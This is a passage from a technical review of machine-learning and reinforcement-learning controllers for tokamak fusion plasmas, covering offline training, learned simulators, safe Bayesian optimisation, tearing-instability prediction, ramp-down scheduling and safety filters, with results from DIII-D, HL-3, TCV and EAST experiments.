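That maximum is a problem because it includes actions nobody took in state s′. The estimates for those actions are guesses, and the maximum selects the most overoptimistic one. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 50 and the records cover only one of them. If the estimates for the other nine have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest will average about 65. An algorithm with access to a simulator would try that action, earn less than expected and correct the estimate. An offline algorithm cannot try the action, so the error remains and the policy drifts towards actions that the records do not cover.

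One remedy keeps the policy near recorded behaviour, for example by subtracting a penalty proportional to (π(s) − a)², the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. Another first trains a model of the plant on the records and then uses that model as a simulator. Designers usually train several such models and lower the reward where their predictions are uncertain:

r − λ·u(s, a).

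Here u measures the uncertainty, such as how much the models disagree, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Char, Abbate and colleagues explain in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control* (2023) that λ is hard to choose because the right value depends on how the controller performs on the real device, and offline training is supposed to avoid testing it there.

These penalties discourage unfamiliar actions, which are not always the dangerous ones. According to Schoellig and colleagues, model-free reinforcement learning has no intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety, whether it learns from a simulator or a fixed dataset.

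### Why records contain few failures

Operators try to stay away from limits, so their records contain few examples of what happens when a limit is crossed. If one discharge in 1,000 crosses a particular limit, a database of 15,000 discharges has about 15 examples, probably with several causes.

Data preparation also removes examples of unsafe operation. For the HL-3 tokamak, researchers selected 832 "successful" discharges with at least half a second of steady operation. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who trained controllers for DIII-D in 2026 also used only the steady phase of each discharge. In their earlier work, Char and colleagues limited every simulated value to the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the records, because the model's errors occasionally grew very large. If a safety limit lies outside that range, the policy can never cross it in training, so a penalty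 for crossing it has no effect.

A physics simulator can produce as many failures as the designer wants. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues at Next Step Fusion used one to train a controller for the start of a discharge on EAST, then ran the controller on 1,024 combinations of targets. It formed a diverted plasma in 86% of them and still had one at the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. For target currents between 300 and 350 kA, only 28% of runs ended with a diverted plasma.

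Adishchev and colleagues used these failures to estimate roughly where the controller works. Success was likely when half the plasma's width, in centimetres, exceeded 0.204 times its current in kiloamperes minus 37.8. This threshold is about 23.5 cm at 300 kA and 34 cm at 350 kA. They also limited the controller's commands to the coils' 12.5 kA maximum, so it could not request a current like the one that ended shot 152246 on the real EAST. They have not tested the controller on hardware, so the accuracy of their estimate is limited by that of the simulator.

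### A learned simulator for HL-3

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model* describes the HL-3 team's simulator, which was trained only on records. The records cover 832 discharges and contain about 1.8 million time slices, one per millisecond. A neural network uses the previous 30 ms of data to predict the next values of the plasma current, six measures of shape and position, and 18 coil currents.

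To simulate a discharge, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. During training, the HL-3 team gradually replaced the recorded inputs with the network's own predictions, so that it learned to continue from slightly wrong values. Together with three other improvements, this cut the average error by at least 59% compared with a standard network of the same type.

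Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues warn in *TOKAMARK* (2026), a benchmark for plasma models, that learned models may "fail silently" outside the conditions of their training data. The HL-3 team trained a model on discharges of 300 to 600 kA and tested it on one of 700 kA. The predicted current was off by 153 kA and never reached 700 kA, although the errors in shape and position stayed fairly small. Adding two to four discharges at 700 kA to the training data cut the error by 90%. That is encouraging for a machine that raises its current in stages, but operators would still have to run the first few discharges at each stage without a reliable model.

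Training a policy on the learned simulator took 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The policy set 17 coil voltages 1,000 times a second. In the first test campaign, it controlled three discharges for 100 ms each. Many of the plasmas disrupted after control returned to the PID system. The team attributes these disruptions to a fast vertical controller that was still in development. In the second campaign, with that controller ready, the same policy ran for 100, 260 and 400 ms in three more discharges, none of which disrupted.

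The policy quickly brought the plasma's shape to its target, including one shape it had not trained on, but the radial and vertical positions kept a steady offset. The six runs show that a policy trained on records can work on a tokamak, but they total about one second of learned control, which is too short to estimate how often the policy would fail.

HL-3's power supplies do not allow the coil currents to cross zero repeatedly, and the policy's training penalised repeated crossings. But the policy's 14 inputs are seven measurements of the plasma and seven targets, with no coil currents, so during a discharge it cannot detect that a current is about to cross zero a second time.

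### Heating and rotation on DIII-D

The Carnegie Mellon work on DIII-D deals with quantities that change more slowly than those the magnetic controllers handle. Char and colleagues trained a model on 15,534 discharges, in steps of 100 ms, to predict how the plasma responds to neutral beams. These are jets of fast atoms that heat the plasma and make it rotate. Their policy set the beams' total power and torque to reach targets for the plasma's normalised pressure and for the difference in rotation between two of its layers.

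They trained the policy on many slightly different versions of the model, a form of domain randomisation, instead of using an uncertainty penalty. This depends on the versions covering the real plasma's behaviour, but tests on recent discharges showed the model was overconfident. Its miscalibration score for pressure was 0.26, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible.

On the machine, Char and colleagues first used the model to choose a fixed power and torque in advance, and the plasma came close to its pressure target. In shot 191611, the policy then controlled the pressure by feedback as the target rose in steps. The pressure overshot the last target and oscillated, and then the plasma disrupted. A fault in the setup is another possible cause, because it made the beam power change by more than the policy requested. In another discharge, the policy tracked the rotation targets poorly.

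Char and colleagues later repeated shot 191611 in simulation. In many versions of the model, the plasma could not reach the second pressure target, and the policy raised the power further. Its reward measured only the distance from the targets, so it did not penalize the extra power. High pressure can make a plasma unstable, so a controller of this kind needs a separate limit on power or on the targets that operators may set.

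Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues extended the work to the full rotation profile, from the centre of the plasma to its edge, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026). They trained 25 models on about 18,000 discharges, with a time step of 20 ms, and added gas injection and microwave heating to the policy's controls. In shot 203022, the rotation followed the changes in target but with a steady offset. The rotation near the centre jumped once, and the researchers could not find the cause.

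The offset was much smaller in simulation. Sonker and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the measurements. The models trained on smooth profiles that a program reconstructs after each discharge, while the policy had to use noisier estimates available in real time. The models also left out actuator delays. More data would not solve all of this, because the records cover more than a decade of upgrades to the machine, and the same commands no longer produce the same discharge.

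### Comparing offline methods

Bao, Sonker and colleagues released the RL4F benchmark with *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026). It contains 945,828 time steps from 5,882 discharges. Its four original tasks were to control the profiles of rotation, density, temperature and pressure. Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026) reports that the benchmark now has six tasks.

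The plasma data in RL4F are synthetic. Bao and colleagues trained a reference model on real DIII-D records, replayed the recorded actuator commands through it and saved the plasma behaviour it predicted. The 12 methods in the benchmark learn from that output and are tested on the same reference model. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it removes the gap between model and machine that caused trouble in shot 203022. The score is the tracking error, so it does not penalise a policy for running close to a stability limit. The benchmark includes no hardware test.

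The rankings also depend heavily on the test. The table compares rotation errors from RL4F, which uses 300 test discharges, with those from a simulated test by Sonker and colleagues on three similar discharges. Only the order within each column can be compared.

| Method | Error, Sonker and colleagues | Error, RL4F |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions | 36.5 | 17.8 |
| TD3BC (stays near recorded actions) | 58.7 | 13.1 |
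| CQL (lowers estimates for unrecorded actions) | 80.8 | 13.6 |
| PPO on learned models, no penalty | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| MOPO (penalises uncertain predictions) | 84.6 | 8.7 |
| MOBILE (penalises disagreement about value) | 33.0 | 26.9 |
| RAMBO (trains against pessimistic models) | 40.1 | 8.0 |

MOPO was second to last of 13 methods in the first test but third of 12 in RL4F. MOBILE fell from third place to last. Sonker and colleagues concluded that conservative penalties made policies too cautious and chose PPO for the machine. The RL4F results do not support that conclusion as a general rule. The rankings probably differ because each penalty suits some datasets and settings better than others, which is the tuning problem Char and colleagues described. A designer without access to the machine has no reliable way to choose between these methods.

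### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Learning about settings that operators have never used requires trying them. Safe Bayesian optimisation chooses trials that should each stay within the limits with high probability. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues applied it to two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland.

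The aim is to find settings x that maximise a performance measure f(x) while keeping every constraint g(x) at or below zero. For an accelerator, g might be the beam loss at one detector minus the allowed loss. Nobody knows f or g in advance, but each trial gives a noisy measurement of both. Starting from settings known to be safe, the method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each setting, this statistical model gives an estimate m(x) of the constraint and a standard deviation s(x), which grows with distance from the settings already tried.
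2. Calculate an upper confidence bound, m(x) + b·s(x), where a larger b means more confidence.
3. Form the safe set, which contains the settings whose upper bounds for all constraints are below zero by a chosen margin.
4. Try a setting from the safe set and add the result to the data.

A good result near the edge of the safe set lowers the upper bound for settings just outside it, so the set expands. Kirschner and colleagues choose the setting with the highest upper bound on performance, which favours settings whose performance looks good or is uncertain. Other versions are designed to test settings at the edge of the safe set.

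Suppose there is one setting, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any trials, the model expects g to be 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and it assumes that the values at two settings a distance r apart have a correlation of

exp(−r²/2ℓ²).

The lengthscale ℓ reflects how smoothly the designer expects g to vary. If a first, noise-free trial at 0.5 gives g = −1, then with b = 2 and no margin, the safe set extends 0.47ℓ on either side of 0.5, or 0.09 for ℓ = 0.2. If a second trial at the upper edge also gives −1, that edge moves to about 0.22 above 0.5.

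With many settings, searching the whole safe set takes too much computing, so Kirschner and colleagues tried a few points close to the best combination so far, estimated the most promising direction and searched along a line in that direction. Their main version kept each new trial within 0.1 of the current best, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the accelerators' own feedback systems might not follow a sudden large change. Across the two machines, they tuned up to 16 settings subject to 224 constraints and describe the results as promising.

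Accelerators suit this approach because operators can stop the beam. On the institute's 1.3-megawatt proton accelerator, a reading above the limit at a single loss detector triggers a protection system. Time is lost and damage is possible, but the machine can usually restart. An elongated plasma cannot be stopped as safely. Safe Bayesian optimisation also works best with few parameters, such as the gains of a PID loop, and cannot directly tune the thousands of weights in a neural network.

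### Exploring with a model of the plant

As, Sukhija and colleagues tried to extend the idea to larger policies in *ActSafe* (2024). Their algorithm learns how the plant responds to commands and keeps track of all the models that are still consistent with the data. It assumes the worst of these models when it judges safety. A new policy π joins the safe set if it is close enough to a policy π′ that is already there:

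P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model, D is an upper bound on how much the cost could rise because the two policies give different commands, and d is the cost budget. ActSafe first runs the safe policies that lead to the least certain parts of the model, which reduces the uncertainty and expands the safe set. It then looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

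As and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, every policy stays within the budget with high probability and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in a finite number of episodes. The budget limits only expected cost, so it can still permit a rare destructive event.

The proof also allows very little movement on a fast plant. For small differences between policies, D includes a term

T²·C·L·Δ/σ,

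where T is the number of steps, C the maximum cost per step, L the plant's sensitivity to commands, Δ the difference between the two policies' commands, and σ the noise. With 10,000 steps, C = 1 and d = 0.01, Δ would have to be less than one ten-billionth of σ/L. For larger problems, As and colleagues use a practical version with a neural-network model. In simulated tests, it violated constraints significantly less often than other methods, but it did not eliminate violations.

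### When the assumptions fail

Both methods need a starting setting that is known to be safe. A designer can take one from a simulator or from past operation, but if it turns out to be unsafe, the first trial can cause damage. On a machine that changes over time, as DIII-D has, a setting that was safe last year may no longer be safe.

The guarantees also require the plant to respond smoothly. In the example above, the safe distance is proportional to the lengthscale ℓ, so a designer who assumes 0.5 when the right value is 0.2 makes the first safe set 2.5 times as wide as it should be. Kirschner and colleagues show the same error on an artificial function, where a lengthscale of 0.5 led the method to choose an unsafe setting immediately after its first trial. Sudden events are especially difficult because, if the only measurement is whether the plasma disrupted, every trial looks equally safe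 until one fails. The method can learn more from a continuous quantity that changes beforehand, such as the gap.

Noise can cause similar errors. ActSafe's proof assumes that each random disturbance is independent of the previous one, and operators who average repeated readings often assume the same of measurement noise. But Xing and colleagues simulated position noise on EXL-50U in which each value kept up to 80% of the last. At 80%, averaging 90 readings is only as good as averaging 10 independent ones, so the true uncertainty is three times the calculated value. Because the Gaussian process estimates the average level of a constraint, a setting whose average is exactly at the limit will exceed it about half the time. The margin in step 3 is meant to prevent this.

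More constraints can make it more likely that at least one confidence bound is wrong. If each of 224 bounds holds with a probability of 99.9%, that chance could be as high as 22%.

Kirschner and colleagues let operators check some of these assumptions as the method runs. During each line search, the program plots the measurements, the confidence bounds and the predicted safe settings. An operator who thinks the safe set is growing too quickly can shorten the lengthscale, which makes the next steps smaller.

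## Limits that must be forecast: instabilities and plasma shutdown

A controller can compare a coil current, or the gap between the plasma and the wall, with its limit because each value can be measured or calculated from sensor readings. Some limits can't be checked this way. A plasma can be stable at one combination of pressure, current and rotation and unstable at a slightly different one, and instruments often show the difference only after the instability has begun. To keep the plasma stable, the controller therefore needs a forecast, and any error in that forecast affects how well it controls the plasma.

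### Tearing instability

Magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around the ring both the long way and the short way. The safety factor, q, is the number of long turns a line makes for each short turn. On the surface where q is 2, every line closes on itself after two long turns, so a small disturbance can reinforce itself. In a tearing instability, the plasma's electrical resistance lets field lines there break and reconnect into separate loops called magnetic islands. Heat escapes easily across an island, so the plasma loses energy.

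High pressure tends to make tearing worse. The pressure difference between the centre and the edge drives part of the plasma's current. An island evens out the pressure across its width, which removes some of that current, and the loss makes the island grow.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, worked on DIII-D with plasmas similar to ITER's standard operating plan, which has a low edge safety factor of about 3 and little rotation. In these plasmas the q = 2 surface lies close to the wall, and an island easily stops rotating and locks in place, which leads to a disruption. In discharge 193273, a conventional controller held the normalised pressure, β_N, at 2.3. (β_N compares the plasma's pressure with that of the magnetic field, adjusted for plasma current and size.) A large tearing instability appeared at 2.6 seconds,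 the pressure never recovered, and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds.

Operators can shrink an existing island by aiming microwaves at it, but in these conditions the plasma often disrupts before this works. They can also run at lower pressure. A discharge with a pressure target of 1.7 stayed stable but performed less well, and under some conditions lowering the pressure also causes tearing. Physics codes that calculate tearing stability are too slow to use during a discharge, so Seo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it.

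### A threshold on predicted risk

They first labelled each moment of past DIII-D discharges as stable or tearing, using signals from magnetic coils. The network learned from these records to predict, 25 ms ahead, β_N and a score between 0 and 1 that they call "tearability". They then used this predictor as the training environment for a policy.

The policy receives profiles of electron density, electron temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure, each at 33 points from the plasma's centre to its edge. It chooses the total power of the neutral beams and the upper triangularity, which is how strongly D-shaped the upper half of the plasma is. Conventional controllers turn these choices into coil currents and settings for each of the eight beams. They also hold the edge safety factor near 3 and keep the beams' torque low.

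If T is the predicted tearability and k a threshold, the reward is

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, the reward is 2.3 at a tearability of 0.49 and −0.01 at 0.51. Raising tearability from 0.51 to 1 lowers the reward by only another 0.49. The reward therefore creates a strong incentive to stay below the threshold but none to stay well below it, since higher pressure is rewarded in full at any tearability under the threshold.

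In each training iteration, the program drew a set of measured profiles at random, the policy chose a beam power and a shape, and the predictor forecast the result 25 ms ahead. A policy trained this way probably learns little about how a choice could leave it without options several seconds later.

Seo and colleagues trained policies with three thresholds and tested each on DIII-D.

| Discharge | Control | Result |
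|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, β_N target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, β_N target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy, k = 0.2 | Tearing at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Policy, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| 193281 | Policy, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, with tearability near 0.7 after 3.5 s |

Only the most cautious policy failed. It kept tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds, and the predictor gave 300 ms of warning before the disruption. The policy then requested less beam power, but the power was already at the lower limit that operators had set to keep the plasma in H-mode. The training had not included this limit. With such a low tearability threshold, the policy often requested power cuts and often hit the limit.

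In another test, discharge 193282, Seo and colleagues added 1.8 megawatts of microwave heating. A fault unrelated to the policy then upset the plasma current. Tearability briefly rose above the threshold before the policy brought it back down, but the plasma eventually disrupted because its current was too low.

Every discharge in the session before 193277 disrupted except the low-pressure reference. From 193277 onward, only 193277 and 193282 disrupted. This comparison somewhat overstates the policy's benefit, because the earlier group includes discharges in which tearing began before the policy took over. The two stable runs at higher thresholds are good evidence that the method can work, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

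### PACMAN

A power plant would have to avoid several instabilities at once with the same heating systems. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe a framework for this called PACMAN, short for "Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning". The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced it in September 2026. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) gives its typical cycle time as about 20 ms. Each cycle has four stages:

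1. Collect the latest measurements and check them for faults, such as an impossible temperature or an old timestamp.
2. Run the prediction models.
3. Turn the predictions into commands.
4. Check for conflicting commands, apply minimum and maximum values, and pass the results to the lower-level control systems.

Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues report five experiments. The last column gives only the time needed to run each model.

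| Task | What it adjusts | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and internal heat-retaining layers by reinforcement learning | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing | Aim of the microwaves | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms |
| Suppress waves that fast particles cause | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Control profiles such as density and rotation | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

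The tearing controller estimates the probability of tearing within a period the operator chooses. DIII-D's gyrotrons, which produce the microwaves, normally drive current over a broad region away from the centre. When the probability passes 10%, the first gyrotron switches to the q = 2 surface, where the extra current helps prevent an island. The second follows at 20%, and so on. In one experiment, the warning came about 200 ms before the expected instability. Turning the mirrors that aim the microwaves takes around 100 ms, so a 25 ms warning would have been too short.

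Rothstein, Seo and colleagues note in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that they held every actuator fixed in these tests except the aim of the microwaves. Changes in stability are therefore easier to attribute to the controller than in the earlier experiments, where beam power and plasma shape changed together.

People set the goals in PACMAN, including the target profiles, the forecast period and the probability at which each gyrotron switches. The reinforcement-learning policy in the first experiment had full control of the heating within fixed limits. The final stage restricts gas valve voltages, beam and microwave power, mirror angles and the currents in some of the coils. Many of these limits also exist in the control systems below it.

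Limits on commands can also interfere with control, as the minimum beam power did in discharge 193277. PACMAN's fault handling has a similar weakness. If an essential measurement is missing, the controller that needs it issues no command, and if two controllers disagree about an actuator, neither command takes effect. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding a default response such as a safe shutdown. They also consider PACMAN too slow for vertical displacement events.

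The framework's modular design makes it faster to change models. Andy Rothstein recalls in gHale (2026), *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, that building the framework and installing the first model took months, while installing the second took a couple of days. Researchers could then retrain and replace a model within a week. This speed suits an experimental machine, but a plant that cannot tolerate disruptions would need longer to test each replacement.

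### False alarms and missed events

Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, describe the predictor behind the tearing experiment. They trained it on 6,050 DIII-D discharges, 1,476 of which had tearing. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.85, which means that 85% of the time it assigns a higher risk to a case that leads to tearing than to one that does not.

Besides that score, the number of false alarms depends on the chosen threshold and on how common tearing is. For example, a predictor with a score of 0.85 could catch 90% of the discharges that tear and raise a false alarm in 20% of the others. If 24% of discharges tear, as in the training data, 1,000 discharges produce about 220 correct warnings, 24 misses and 151 false alarms. If only 1% tear, they produce 9 correct warnings, 1 miss and 198 false alarms, so 96% of the alarms are false.

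The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Redirecting one gyrotron sacrifices only some current drive, so the controller can reasonably do it at a risk of 10%. Ending the discharge is a much greater loss and takes the plasma through another dangerous phase. Farre-Kaga and colleagues smooth the risk estimate over time, which reduces false alarms from noisy measurements but also delays real warnings.

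A late warning can be as bad as none, so Farre-Kaga and colleagues count a warning less than 100 ms before tearing as a miss. This affected only 21 of the 1,476 cases. They measure warning time from the last moment the risk crosses the threshold, because measuring from the first crossing would inflate it. At a threshold of 0.2, most warnings came more than half a second before tearing.

By the researchers' count, the predictor was correct in nine of the test session's 11 discharges. Both misses occurred at a lower plasma current, when a different instability triggered the tearing. The predictor had no input that could reveal this instability, so a different alarm threshold would probably not have helped.

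Even the count of successes is uncertain. In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) cover eight discharges from the same session and label three of them differently from Farre-Kaga and colleagues. Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe 199605 and 199606 as successful avoidance and 199599 as unstable, while Sonker, Capone and colleagues report tearing in the first two and none in the third. The two groups also credit different methods. Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe changing the aim of the microwaves in real time, while Sonker, Capone and colleagues describe choosing heating profiles before each discharge and then holding them fixed.

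Both accounts treat discharge 199607 as a success, but *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026), which analyses fluctuations in the plasma, reports renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds. Farre-Kaga and colleagues count a tearing event only if the magnetic signal stays above a set strength for 50 ms, so a weak or brief island may not qualify. Different definitions could explain some of the disagreement. A predictor trained on one definition can miss events that count under another.

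Sonker, Capone and colleagues report that they avoided tearing in four of eight discharges, compared with 14 of 61 similar past discharges. If the true success rate were still 14 in 61, four or more successes in eight would occur about 9% of the time. They acknowledge that eight discharges are too few for statistical significance.

Successful control also makes a predictor harder to evaluate. If an alarm leads to action and no tearing follows, the action may have worked or the alarm may have been false. Researchers can tell which only by sometimes withholding the action, as in this session's reference discharge, where tearing began at 2.7 seconds. Withholding it is acceptable on DIII-D but much less so on ITER. Retraining on controlled discharges without accounting for the intervention could even cause the predictor to classify dangerous states as safe.

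### Planning a shutdown

Operators normally end a discharge with a ramp-down, a gradual reduction of the plasma's current and energy. One danger is the density limit. Its usual measure is the Greenwald fraction,

f = nπa²/I,

where n is the average density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a is half the plasma's width in metres, and I is the plasma current in millions of amperes. Disruption becomes likely near f = 1. Particles leave the plasma slowly, so a quick cut in current raises f. With density and width unchanged, a plasma at f = 0.8 reaches 1.0 when its current has fallen by only 20%. A slower ramp avoids this but keeps the plasma at high energy for longer, and shrinking the plasma too fast lowers the edge safety factor.

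The risk of disruption can rise steeply with current. Wang and colleagues, who planned ramp-downs for TCV, cite a high-performance campaign at JET in which most disruptions occurred during shutdown. In one type of plasma, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

Wang and colleagues had 311 ramp-downs for training, only five of them in the relevant high-performance range, and those five were incomplete. To learn from so little data, they built basic physics into the model. The plasma's stored energy W, for example, follows

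dW/dt = −W/τ + P_ohmic − P_radiated + P_heating,

where τ is the time the plasma retains its energy and the P terms are the power from its own current, the power lost as radiation, and external heating. The model learns a formula for τ from the data, and a neural network can adjust the result by at most 25%. The model simulates about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor.

Unlike the live controllers on TCV and DIII-D, this policy has time as its only input, so its output is a fixed schedule for plasma current, elongation, width and beam power. Each candidate schedule ran in many simulations with different starting conditions and physical properties. The goal was to reach 40 kA and 0.5 kJ quickly while staying within the limits.

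The limits are proxies for disruption, which the model does not simulate. Because some of them predict disruption only weakly, Wang and colleagues used a soft limit of 0.8 and a hard limit of 1.0 for the Greenwald fraction, with a penalty 50 times as large for crossing the hard limit. A penalty applied only when the estimated chance of crossing a limit exceeded 5%, so a schedule that crossed a hard limit in 4% of simulations incurred no penalty for it. Demanding no violations would probably have made the ramp-downs too slow.

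They retrained the model and revised the schedule between sessions.

| Discharges on TCV | Schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Existing, 140 kA | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | First learned schedule | Reached the goal, then disrupted |
| 81741, 81745 | Used to fix a software fault | Not a clean test |
| 81751 | Revised | Vertical displacement event |
| 81830 | Revised to allow for gap errors | Ended at low current and energy |
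| 82875, 82876 | Retrained, 140 kA | Ended below the goal current |
| 82877, 82878 | Retrained, 170 kA | Ended below the goal current |

The last two were "predict-first" tests, for which Wang and colleagues calculated a range of outcomes before the discharges. The starting current was 20% higher than before, and the database contained no ramp-down from such a plasma. In discharge 82878, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range. The predictions were accurate for energy and density, but poor shape control caused larger errors. In 82877, the beams lost power and a tearing instability was present at the start, neither of which the model included. The plasma moved further from the prediction but still ended safely.

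The learned schedules significantly reduced the energy left when the plasma ended, compared with five earlier high-performance discharges. The reduction in current was significant only when the two software-fault discharges were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and the machine's condition changes over time. They also suggest that a human expert with the same fast simulator might find similar schedules, which would make the simulator more important than the learning algorithm.

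### Fixed schedules or a live policy

*Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2024), a simulation study of SPARC, makes the clearest case for fixed schedules. A live policy usually needs some trial and error before it works on a real machine, and SPARC and ITER can tolerate few disruptions. Engineers can instead run the policy in simulation under different conditions and save its commands as a library of schedules. They can then inspect each schedule and test it in a more detailed simulator before programming it into the machine.

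Their policy also takes the limits as inputs. If operators learn that a limit is too loose, they can enter a stricter value and generate new schedules in seconds without retraining. Under the stricter settings, some schedules still broke the limit on how fast the plasma may lose energy. Wang, So and colleagues suspect that no schedule could have met that limit in those cases, because the plasma loses energy abruptly when it leaves H-mode.

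The main objection to a fixed schedule is that it cannot respond to surprises. Sonker, Capone and colleagues note that their preset heating profiles cannot adapt to a sudden instability or a change in impurities. Surprises are common, as JET's record of failures in heating and other subsystems showed. A library of schedules helps only if it contains a suitable one and something selects it in time, which again requires judging the plasma in real time.

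Wang, So and colleagues acknowledge this objection. They also ran their policy live in the more detailed simulator, where it brought the plasma current down while staying within the limits. They present this as a step towards real-time disruption avoidance. After the TCV tests, Wang and colleagues suggested that impurities and tearing might require real-time adjustments or a library.

A live policy can react to an unexpected event, but it may not have learned a useful reaction in training. For the first high-power discharges on a new machine, fixed schedules seem the better choice, because engineers can check them thoroughly and an untested policy could make a fault worse. The case for fixed schedules weakens as operators gain experience with the policy on existing machines. A fixed schedule also relies on feedback controllers to follow it, so engineers need to check those controllers too.

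### Steering into the predictor's errors

The schedule for discharge 81751 kept the vertical growth rate tolerable only with perfect control of the gap on the inner side, which was unrealistic. A small error in that gap raised the growth rate about tenfold, and the plasma was lost. The training simulations had not varied the gap, so the algorithm was not trained to avoid schedules that worked only when the gap was right.

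Wang and colleagues added random gap errors to the simulations. The new schedule kept the plasma wider and therefore closer to the outer wall, which helps stabilise it. In discharge 82875, similar gap errors hardly affected the growth rate, even though the plasma was taller.

A policy can exploit errors in a learned risk score, just as it can exploit errors in a simulator. Seo and colleagues reward the policy for high pressure and low predicted risk, including in states whose risk the predictor underestimates. The predictor may have been accurate on average over past discharges and still be wrong in the states the policy steers the plasma towards.

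Some of the checks on their policy cannot detect this. In 1,000 states drawn from past experiments, the policy reduced tearability in 98.6% of the unstable cases, but this was measured with the same predictor used in training. Seo and colleagues also found that the inputs in their controlled discharges were within the range of the training data. That is reassuring, but a combination of inputs can be new even when each value is within range, and the policy changed the triangularity much more than operators usually do. A second predictor, trained separately and not used to train the policy, would be a more independent check.

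Measurement errors matter more near the tearability threshold. In Seo and colleagues' analysis of discharge 193280, changing the electron temperature by 10% changed the predicted tearability by about 10% on average, and the same change in density changed it by about 20%. The policy kept tearability just below the threshold of 0.5, so errors of this size could hide a crossing.

The threshold is also hard to translate into an accident rate. In discharge 193281, tearability stayed near 0.7 for the rest of the main phase without a disruptive instability. If the plasma had really had a 70% chance of tearing in every 25 ms, it would have had practically no chance of lasting one second. The score may still rank states usefully by risk, but a designer cannot read k = 0.5 as a 50% chance of tearing, or use it to show that a controller would meet ITER's disruption budget.

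## Filters that correct commands before they reach the actuators

A safety filter is a program between the policy and the actuators that checks each command while the plant runs. It can stop a bad command that a policy issues in an unfamiliar state. The rewards, cost budgets and fixed schedules described so far cannot do this because they take effect before the discharge. A filter uses only the command and the state of the plant, so the same filter works with any policy. But it needs an accurate model, a good estimate of the plant's state, and enough time and actuator power for its corrections to work.

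### The nearest safe command

A plant can leave its recoverable region before it crosses any limit, so a filter that only compared measurements with limits would often act too late. Filters instead rely on an invariant set, which is a set of states within the limits from which some permitted command always keeps the plant inside the set. The recoverable region is the largest such set.

Several commands may keep the plant inside, and most filters choose the one closest to the policy's:

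minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to u keeping the plant in the safe set.

If the policy's command is already safe, it is its own nearest safe command and passes unchanged.

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model*, the work on HL-3, describes a much cruder filter, which limits coil voltage changes to 20 volts per millisecond regardless of the state of the plasma. At that rate, a coil takes 10 ms to go from +100 to −100 volts, during which a displacement that grows at 400 per second increases 55-fold. HL-3 had a separate controller for fast vertical control, but a policy that did this job itself could lose control of the plasma because of the limit.

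There are four main kinds of filter. All of them take the estimated state of the plant and the policy's command as inputs.

| Filter | Calculated in advance | Calculated at each step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A function that is positive inside the safe set | How fast the plant may approach the edge | Nearest command that respects that speed |
| Predictive filter | A small set of states that a simple controller can hold | A backup plan that ends in that set | First command of the plan |
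| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | The whole recoverable region | The safety margin of the current state | The policy's command, or one that preserves the margin |
| Shield | The safe actions in each state of a discrete model | Whether the proposed action is safe | The policy's action or a safe substitute |

### A barrier filter on vertical position

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

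dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all.

The unstable plasma from earlier follows dz/dt = γz + bu, with γ = 400 per second and b·u_max = 12 metres per second. Suppose that the designer puts the upper edge of the safe set at 2 cm and chooses α = 200 per second. Then h = 0.02 − z, and the condition becomes

bu ≤ α(0.02 − z) − γz.

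At z = 1.5 cm, the right-hand side is 1 − 6 = −5 m/s. If the policy proposes +0.2 u_max, which would push the plasma further up, the filter replaces it with −5/12 u_max (about −0.42 u_max). Without the filter, the plasma would pass the point of no return at 3 cm about 1.4 ms later. The filtered command still lets the plasma drift upward, but at only 1 m/s, slowing as it approaches the edge.

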